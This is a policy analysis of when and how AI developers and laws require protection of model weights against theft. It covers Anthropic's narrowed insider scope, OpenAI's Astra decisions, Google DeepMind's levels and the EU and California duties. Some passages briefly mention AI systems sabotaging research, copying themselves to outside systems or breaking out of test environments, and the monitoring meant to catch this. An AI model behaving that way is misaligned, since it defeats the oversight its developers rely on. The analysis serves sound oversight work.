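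### Staff, audits and exceptions

The standard called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic reported 5.2%, just above the minimum. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow. A fast-growing company can hire more security staff while their share falls, and Anthropic may have counted differently the second time, so the drop is weak evidence that it reduced its security effort, though it does suggest that the percentage is a poor measure of security.

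Anthropic also pointed to several certificates for general security management. These are useful evidence that a company follows recognised procedures, but they don't test whether a capable criminal group could steal the weights. The standard required plans for closer checks, including attacks staged by well-known experts and sample-based audits of whether the controls worked in operation. The outside auditors of the initial design had suggested important improvements. Anthropic said it had also run simulated attacks, but it published no results.

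Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Exceptions matter because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy of the weights, and any large company has some for old systems or urgent projects. The count of 100 controls doesn't show how many systems were exempt from them.

### Which attackers counted

The scope of the standard is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May.

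| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Criminal hacking groups and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on software flaws nobody else knows of |
| Terrorist organisations | Insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it |
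| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders who are working for a state |
| Employees without access to those systems | |
| State-backed programmes using broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This makes sense for weapons, because a state that can already run a biological weapons programme gains little from a model that helps people with an undergraduate degree. It makes less sense for a model that is good at AI research, because a state with its own chips and engineers could gain more from such a model than an amateur could.

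### The footnote that changed on 14 May

Until 14 May, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard covered an engineer who stole the weights for money or out of a grudge. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic described the update on its website as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

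The footnote defines an insider's sophistication by access, not skill. A "basic" insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A new graduate who can request access to the servers running Claude therefore counts as more sophisticated than an expert hacker in the accounts department who can't. Read literally, the definitions both cover someone who can request access but doesn't have it today.

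Anthropic's May 2025 standard promised robust controls against basic insiders but left out the employees who could most easily steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees without this exception.

Anthropic still had measures that applied to the people the change excluded. Two-person approval mainly constrains staff who are authorized to use the weights, and a limit on outbound data slows a dishonest engineer as much as a hacker. In the same footnote, Anthropic committed to strengthening its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels. However, it no longer had to show that these measures were good enough to stop the people it had excluded.

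The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also less clear in practice. Criminal groups, which stayed in scope, often get in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can reach the weights, the attacker has the same access as a sophisticated insider. Protecting well against organised crime therefore requires withstanding much of what a malicious insider could do. An insider still has advantages over a hacker, including believable reasons for requests, colleagues' trust and knowledge of what the company monitors.

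### Anthropic's reasons

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger at its CBRN-3 threshold came from many people having access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly change the risk.

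The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable as far as likelihood goes, since many thousands of users can look for a jailbreak and only a limited number of people can get at the weights. But Anthropic expected to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, whereas it can never withdraw stolen weights. A single employee who puts the weights on the internet also gives everyone an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared. A thief who keeps the model or sells it to a single buyer does less damage of this kind.

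For its AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic relied on the claim that the main danger was sabotage by AI systems, not theft. But its policy still required the ASL-3 Security Standard there, and that standard addresses theft. The requirement would be hard to explain if theft hardly mattered, although good security might also help stop a model from copying itself to outside systems.

The argument is weaker still for models well above the threshold. ASL-4 security was required only at AI R&D-5, when AI dramatically accelerates progress, so ASL-3 had to protect every model in between, including one just short of doubling the pace of AI research. Such a model would be worth a great deal to a rival company, and the easiest way to get it might be to pay someone who already had access.

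### Whether Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it

A reader of Obsolete's article on the launch commented that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week earlier. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the article, agreed that this was a more significant retreat than the missing ASL-4 definition he had written about. Anthropic had announced the change on its website and explained it in the policy's changelog, but outsiders had only eight days before the launch to notice and object. When Lovely asked about policy changes in general, a spokesperson said Anthropic had a defined process for them.

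Critics charged that Anthropic had built what security it could and then adjusted the requirement to fit. The timing supports them, because by 14 May staff had been using near-final versions of Opus 4 for some time and Anthropic must have had a good idea of what its security could do. There is also evidence that the old wording was unclear. According to one employee who advised on the policy, some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 security should stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing weights, while others had believed it did not require protection against such staff. The employee thought the stricter interpretation was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the looser one even without limits on outbound data.

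A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic corrected wording that committed it to more than most of those responsible had intended. Both explanations could be true. If nobody settles what a standard means before its deadline, the company will probably choose an interpretation it can meet.

A narrower charge is that Anthropic was out of compliance before 14 May. The old, stricter wording would have applied once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it would have covered stored weights as well as released models. If Anthropic reached that conclusion in early May, it must have met the old wording, used interim measures such as an isolated network, or briefly broken its policy. If it reached the conclusion only after 14 May, it did so within the eight days before the launch. Nothing public shows which happened, though publishing two dates would settle most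 of the question.

### How many people the footnote excluded

Anthropic's argument that few employees could steal the weights depends on how many people the footnote covers. The policy doesn't define "systems that process model weights", which could mean a few tightly guarded servers or every machine that runs a copy of Claude.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard. The standard is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams, and Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could, with an executive's backing, get physical access to machines that hold the weights. He thought there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the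 risk in the following year.

Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models run. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy there, said the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Karnofsky took "insiders" to include people at partner companies, whereas Habryka and those he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that this broader definition covered 2,000–3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50–100.

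The number of people with access greatly affects the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 1% a year with 100 people and about 22% with 2,500. The true gap is narrower, because most of the larger group would find theft much harder than the smaller group would, but Anthropic's reasoning about a small number of employees works only for the smaller group.

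Karnofsky disputed the larger figure, saying he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems, which is much broader than authorised access to weights. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and was not sure, "even after asking around", why the footnote was worded as it was. He guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights out, and promised to push for clearer wording.

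The espionage scenario is unlikely, as Habryka said. He had no objection to Anthropic leaving its largest American competitors out of scope if it did so openly. The confusion over the wording is more worrying. Six months after Anthropic narrowed the standard, an employee working on the policy could not say exactly whom it excluded, so outsiders had little chance of judging whether Anthropic complied.

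### What early activation achieved

The standard began weakening before the May footnote. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) wanted ASL-3 security under which states could not steal weights "without significant expense". This required Anthropic to make a targeted state operation expensive, though not to prevent one. In October 2024 Anthropic put such operations out of scope, and in May 2025 it did the same for most of the insiders a state would want to recruit. A state spy agency may well find it cheaper to bribe or threaten an engineer than to develop a new cyberattack, and Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to be protected against either.

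Even so, the controls were real, and Anthropic did not report removing any of them when it changed the footnote. A criminal group trying to steal Opus 4 in June 2025 would probably have faced much better defences than under ASL-2. Anthropic could also fix faults in the controls before its tests clearly showed that a model was dangerous. It activated the standard because of the danger that amateurs would make weapons. Protection against criminals and terrorists is most of what the company needed for that danger, though one insider's leak could still undo it.

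For AI research, activating ASL-3 early achieved much less. The most likely thieves of a valuable research model are states and rival companies, and the people best placed to help them are the staff who work with the weights. As in the expected-cost comparison above, early security is harder to justify if it stops only some of the thefts that matter. Nobody knows what share of the theft risk comes from the attackers Anthropic left out. If it is large, early ASL-3 security is still useful but can't substitute for the stronger security that would have to come next.

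The standard's changing scope also makes Anthropic's promises about timing harder to assess. A company can have a standard in place before a deadline either by doing the work sooner or by lowering the requirements, and Anthropic seems to have done some of both.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, this commitment holds whatever Anthropic's competitors do. But Anthropic describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" whose details may change.

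Version 3.4 does cover the insiders excluded in 2025, in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by people and models. This might catch a dishonest engineer, but discovering a theft afterwards would not bring the weights back.

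## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others time their security upgrades, 2023 to 2026

Other developers have also promised stronger protection for the weights of dangerous models, but they differ from Anthropic and from each other mainly on when the upgrade must happen. A developer can start upgrading based on a forecast, before the model exists, or wait for a test warning, a confirmed finding or the release date. OpenAI adopted a forecast-based rule in 2023 and dropped half of it in 2025. In August 2026, it tightened security for a model whose weights already existed.

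### OpenAI's forecast rule of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's first policy. Staff would rate each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included AI research. They would do this twice, with and without safeguards such as refusals. The rating with safeguards decided whether OpenAI could release the model. The rating without them decided how well OpenAI had to guard the weights, which was sensible because a thief can remove the safeguards.

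OpenAI promised to harden its security against theft if a model reached, or was "forecasted to reach," at least High risk, and to finish the work "by the time we hit" that level. The deadline therefore depended on when a model reached High, regardless of when it was tested or released. If the forecasts were right, the new security would be in place before any High-risk weights existed.

OpenAI gave security hardening as its example of a measure that needs "adequate lead time". It planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with model size, and to have staff send leaders a monthly report with early warnings. It also promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's testing interval at the time was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

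In one of the framework's two invented scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model now in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training until it has safeguards and security against "all newly relevant actors". If that security takes twelve months to build, as in the worked timeline, the model will be finished about six months late or more.

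In the other scenario, OpenAI makes sure that its security is good enough only after staff give a High persuasion rating to a model that "has just been trained". Nobody forecast the rating, so the weights existed before anyone checked how well they were protected. OpenAI's own illustration thus shows that the rule depended on accurate forecasts.

OpenAI left its security team to choose the controls for the hardened security instead of setting a fixed standard. These might include immediately restricting access to a short list of named people. The team would design the controls to stop whoever was likely to want to steal the model, which for a highly persuasive model meant foreign disinformation groups. Matching the defence to the likely thief saves effort, but outsiders had no specific level of security to hold the company to.

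### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the Low and Medium levels and moved persuasion to other policies. The three remaining areas were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

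| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers High security | A model reaches High, or staff forecast that it will | A model reaches High |
| When High security is due | "by the time we hit" High | "as they are developed" |
| What triggers Critical measures | A model reaches Critical, or staff forecast that it will | The same |
| When staff test | Before, during and after training, and at each doubling of effective compute | Before deployment, and at a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |

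OpenAI now requires High models to have safeguards against misuse "before they are deployed" and "appropriate security controls as they are developed". The security controls are due during development, but staff normally decide whether a model is High from a report they compile shortly before deployment, when most of the development is over. OpenAI can therefore meet the security requirement only if it raises its security before it has the rating.

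Under the new version of its framework, OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards" if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This is weaker than its 2023 promise to finish the safeguards by the time a model reached High. OpenAI listed twelve changes in the new version, but did not list the removal of the forecast trigger for High models.

OpenAI kept the forecast rule for Critical. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" that level need extra security during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. But OpenAI had not decided what Critical security should consist of, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified a standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out this gap and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds themselves, especially the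 one for cyberattacks. Taken literally, the promise would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standard, before putting any of the security in place. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which a written standard alone could not do.

The High standard is more concrete. It includes layered defences, strong login checks, logged and strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks and outside audits. OpenAI wants these controls to protect against both outsiders and insiders. It does not exclude staff with access to the weights, whereas Anthropic did a month later. But the standard does not name a class of attacker that the controls must stop, so nobody can place it on RAND's scale.

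OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which level a model has reached and whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leaders decide and can act without the group, though the company's board can reverse their decisions. The leaders can also relax the safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI remains more protective than that developer.

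### Security for a model that does AI research

OpenAI sets the High threshold for AI self-improvement at a model whose effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such a model requires High security but no new safeguards on use. The High threshold serves as a safety buffer for the Critical one. OpenAI explained that it would need to invest heavily in security before a model reached Critical, and that the High threshold would mark the point by which it should have made much of that progress.

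OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and gives an early and a late sign of this. The early sign is an AI agent that does better research than any human scientist. The late sign is that a jump between model generations, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm the late sign, the model would have been doing valuable work for months. If the pace had to last three months, OpenAI would have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 pace, while requiring only High security.

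A High rating also requires the same security in all three areas. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since mid-2025, so a High rating for self-improvement would add no required security controls. The required security would then stay the same until full automation, even if a model tripled the speed of OpenAI's research.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September, is still below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. In one of the five tests OpenAI relied on, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78%, below OpenAI's warning mark. Astra also did better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI noted that this is weak evidence of how well it could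 run a full-scale training project.

The threshold concerns how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with Astra's help, and none of the five tests measures that. A model that can solve most such bugs may already be quite useful to a research team. The rating made little difference to weight security this time, because Astra's cyberattack abilities required stricter measures anyway. The rating would matter for a model that was exceptional at research but ordinary at hacking, though such a model seems unlikely because the two skills overlap.

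### Precautionary ratings, from ChatGPT Agent to Astra

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help with biological weapons.

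Anthropic's policy at the time required this precaution, but OpenAI's did not. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework doesn't specify how to treat a model while the question is unresolved, so OpenAI's leaders could stop taking the precaution without changing the policy.

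Fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was still in doubt about biology and treated Astra as High "precautionarily". Astra passed the warning mark on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three had become too easy to be informative. Astra scored 63% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, about twice the 31% mark OpenAI took from expert scores. On a test of common laboratory protocols it scored 45%, below the 54% mark. Both scores are upper estimates, because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion.

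It is harder to establish whether these ratings improved weight security. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and "additional security controls". OpenAI therefore planned security upgrades before it made the precautionary rating, as it should have. It did not describe those controls there or say when they took effect.

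In February 2026 OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. This rating required new safeguards on use and measures against the model misbehaving in large-scale internal use. It required no new protection of the weights, because the High security standard was already required for biology.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. Because of this rating, it introduced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

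OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and on tests run "over the past few days". Its framework would have allowed it to act on a forecast, but the trigger here was a test result, and by then Astra's weights existed. The order of events was the same as under the wait-for-results rule in the worked timeline, except that OpenAI acted while still uncertain, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating.

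The system card describes the new protection for Astra's checkpoints as encryption and tighter access controls. A thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key to read it. Encryption protects stored copies well, but most systems must decrypt the weights in a chip's memory to run the model, and an attacker with enough access could still read them there. Giving fewer people and programs access to the key would make that attack harder.

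| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and tightens security |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still paused, and so is OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind |
| 28 August | The large training run restarts under the new requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

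The release came 27 days after the first announcement. In 2023 Anthropic thought that protecting weights against determined states would take years of planning. OpenAI may have done much of the work before August, or its standard for Critical security may be less demanding. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI has not named the attackers that Astra's weight protections are meant to stop.

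OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) organises the company's safeguards around two dangers: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. It does not list theft of the weights separately, although a thief would have the model without any of the safeguards meant to stop misuse. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as future work.

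OpenAI's best example of security before training is the paused reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not resume the run until the stricter requirements were in place. But it made that decision under pressure after the July break-in at Hugging Face, not because a rule required it, and most of the requirements concerned models breaking out of their test environments.

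OpenAI paused some other training for two weeks and wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring of models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring is aimed at misbehaving models and would catch few human thieves, so only part of the expense can be attributed to securing weights. By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, beginning with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for models still in research.

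### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May of that year, when it considered the risks beyond the reach of existing models. It defined capability thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and planned "early warning evaluations" to alert it before a model reached one. It aimed to run these evaluations for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. When a model triggered an alert, the company would write a security and deployment plan that weighed the risks against the benefits.

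With a sixfold interval, a test would need a margin of more than six to be sure of triggering the alert in time, by the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's buffer. Google gave no figure for its margin. The plan also came after the alert, so the alert had to come early enough for Google to write the plan and then build whatever it required.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version in February, adding a recommended security level for each CCL, with levels that correspond roughly to RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version, Google recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms. These are the clearest security targets that any large developer has attached to AI research, because they identify the attackers the weights should be safe from. SL4 is meant to stop the standard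 operations of leading state agencies, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover states that target the company.

Google has not set a date for reaching either level. The recommendation applies once Google concludes that a model has reached the CCL or is about to. Under the April 2026 rule, a critical AI research model needs adequate security before further development. The rule could stop a training run, but it can't protect the checkpoint that led Google to its conclusion. It also leaves little time to build SL4, since RAND expected some of the work at the higher levels to take years.

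Google has a reasonable answer to this objection. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in September that it continued to apply security measures "before specific CCL thresholds are reached" as part of its normal development of models. A large company that already protects its search engine and email against state hackers may have much of the necessary security in place. But Google did not specify a level of security for this practice, and it would not break the framework by doing less. In February 2025 the company reported that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, but this concerns testing and governance, not the security of the weights.

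In April 2026 Google added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains, and combined AI research with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, lists the new thresholds and a higher standard, Security Level 2+, as the main improvements. It also describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

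### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies. Most of the policies from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tie security to a finding about a finished or nearly finished model.

Magic, a small company that makes coding models, is the clearest contrast with a forecast rule. Its 2024 policy, quoted earlier, calls for RAND's measures only "if and when we observe evidence" of dangerous proficiency. Magic would run its full set of danger tests only after a finished training run had produced a model that scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark, and the security work would come after those tests. With the worked timeline's invented figures, the finished weights would be under-protected for at least thirteen months. The policy is understandable, because a small company whose models are far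 from dangerous has better uses for its money, but it becomes risky when a model improves quickly between one training run and the next.

Meta's February 2025 framework calls for limited access and protection against theft once the company rates a model High or Critical. At Critical, Meta also stops development, but the protection needs to be only as strong as is "commercially practicable". Microsoft's framework, from the same month, reserves protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models that it has assessed as high-risk. Amazon promised to apply safety and security measures once it determined that a model had reached one of its critical thresholds.

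xAI took a different approach. In August 2025 it stated that its security was already good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. A standing level of security that doesn't depend on any test is, in principle, the best answer to the timing problem, since it covers the first checkpoint as well as the last. Its value depends on whether the statement is true, and xAI offered no outside confirmation in the framework.

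None of the leading Chinese developers is among METR's twelve. DeepSeek and several others publish the weights of their main models, so theft matters to them mostly in the months before release.

### What independent ratings found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

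Security against theft was scored as part of risk treatment, together with safeguards on use and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and a company that copied the best practices would have scored 54%. The median is poor given that RAND had already published a detailed list of security measures, though the score does not measure security separately. The researchers wanted companies to pair each warning sign with a specific level of protection, chosen in advance, and to promise to pause if they could not reach it. Companies tended instead to promise to develop protections later, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

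Some companies also weakened their promises from one version to the next without clearly justifying the change, as OpenAI did when it removed the forecast trigger for High models. Such rules are hard to compare over time unless companies explain each change.

These scores measure what the companies wrote, and the researchers acknowledged that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. A company with weak security could score well by making detailed promises, while a vague policy would earn a bad score even if the company's security were excellent. OpenAI's response to Astra was stricter in some ways than its framework required, while Anthropic, which scored highest, had narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it. The ratings are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments than of whether its weights are safe.

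### The timing rules compared

The last column of this table shows only whether a developer must have the stronger security in place before it trains the first model that needs it. The entries for OpenAI and Google are from the versions those companies were applying in 2026, unless the table gives another date.

| Developer | Trigger for stronger security | Security required | Binding before training? |
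|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 version | High reached or forecast | Hardened against likely thieves; no fixed level | Yes, if the forecast comes in time |
| OpenAI, High | High reached, usually decided before release | A list of controls; no class of attacker named | No, though due "as they are developed" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Critical reached or forecast | Not specified in the framework; development halts until it is | Yes, if the forecast comes in time |
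| Google DeepMind | Early-warning test or assessment | Recommended levels; SL3 and SL4 for AI research in September 2025 | No, but can block further development |
| Magic, 2024 | Evidence of dangerous proficiency | Measures from RAND's report | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Model rated High or Critical | Limited access and protection against theft | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Model assessed as high-risk | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | No |
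| Amazon, 2025 | Critical threshold reached | Security measures; no fixed level | No |
| xAI, 2025 | None; a standing level | Protection against motivated non-state thieves | In effect yes, if xAI maintains it |

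## Laws that attach security duties before any capability test, 2025 and 2026

Company policies mostly tie stronger security to a test result or, at best, a forecast. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead tie it to the number of operations a developer plans to use in training a model, which the developer knows before training starts. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in both states. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

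When a developer reserves chips for a training run, it can calculate from the size of the cluster when the run will cross a compute threshold. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (invented figures) would pass 10²⁵ operations on the sixth day and 10²⁶ after 58 days, and would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁶ by the end of a five-month run. In the worked timeline, the capability test result arrives at month 6, so a duty that starts with the training run applies six months earlier.

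### The EU's duty and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's preamble, explains that this is because developers set aside computing power for a training run well in advance.

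Developers of these models must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. On that view, the cybersecurity duty covers the first checkpoint, though a court could disagree.

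The EU AI Act requires developers to have adequate security, while the American laws mainly require them to describe their security. The Act does not specify what level of security is adequate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) offers one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the Act some other way.

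Signatories promise to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given the model's "current and expected capabilities". A signatory therefore can't wait for a test result before deciding whom to defend against.

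The Code does not name state attackers and covers them only if the developer expects them, although few leading developers could plausibly claim that no state is interested. The Code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's May 2025 standard. It requires signatories to run background checks on staff with access to the systems that process weights, whom Anthropic's standard left out.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, lists the measures for unreleased weights. Signatories keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, which addresses RAND's concern about forgotten copies. They encrypt stored weights, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and review who has access at least every six months. A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

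The Code also lets signatories stage the measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This is reasonable for early checkpoints, but it means the amount of computation only triggers the duty. How strong the security must be still depends on the developer's own judgement of a half-trained model's capability.

Signatories must also estimate in their safety frameworks when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and give reasons. If a signatory can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must add protections before continuing development. Signatories must show their estimates to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, whereas in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI kept such estimates mostly for their own leaders.

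A signatory must also finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In the example above, a developer that reserves its chips on the day training starts would have to notify by day 14 and finish the framework by day 42, more than three months before the finished weights exist. The framework needs only a high-level description of current and planned measures, but a detailed report is due before the model goes on the market. That report covers the Security Goal and how far the measures match guidance such as RAND's.

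### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. As in the expected-cost comparison, theft does less harm when an open model of similar ability exists.

The exemption has two weaknesses. First, a model can be worse than an open one overall but better at one dangerous task, and the Code does not specify how to compare them. Second, any half-trained model is worse than the best open model, so a developer could argue that its checkpoints are exempt until they overtake it. The Commission treats the whole training run as part of one model's lifecycle, which counts against that argument, but the exemption's wording doesn't rule it out.

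### Models that never leave the company

A company might keep a model that automates AI research for internal use only. In a study of internal use, Kwon and Casper concluded that the EU rules probably cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. They found one narrow exemption, for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

A developer could try to claim that exemption for a model that does AI research, but a model that also writes the company's product code would not qualify. Even when the rules do apply, the main document for an internal model is the general framework, because the detailed report is never due for a model that never goes on the market.

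Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

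The security provision applies only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers could train a model above the compute threshold without having to describe its security.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against both insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by describing weak practices and following them. Companies must follow the framework they publish, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum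 penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. The law gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so Anthropic could legally have explained the change three weeks after the launch. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

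SB 53 covers internal models. Developers must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively" and that nobody independently checks the summaries.

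SB 53 is weakest on theft, because a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The developer would have no duty to tell the state if a rival copied a model and used it for research. The whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers thefts resulting in damage to or loss of property. An employee responsible for these risks might therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company does not have to report.

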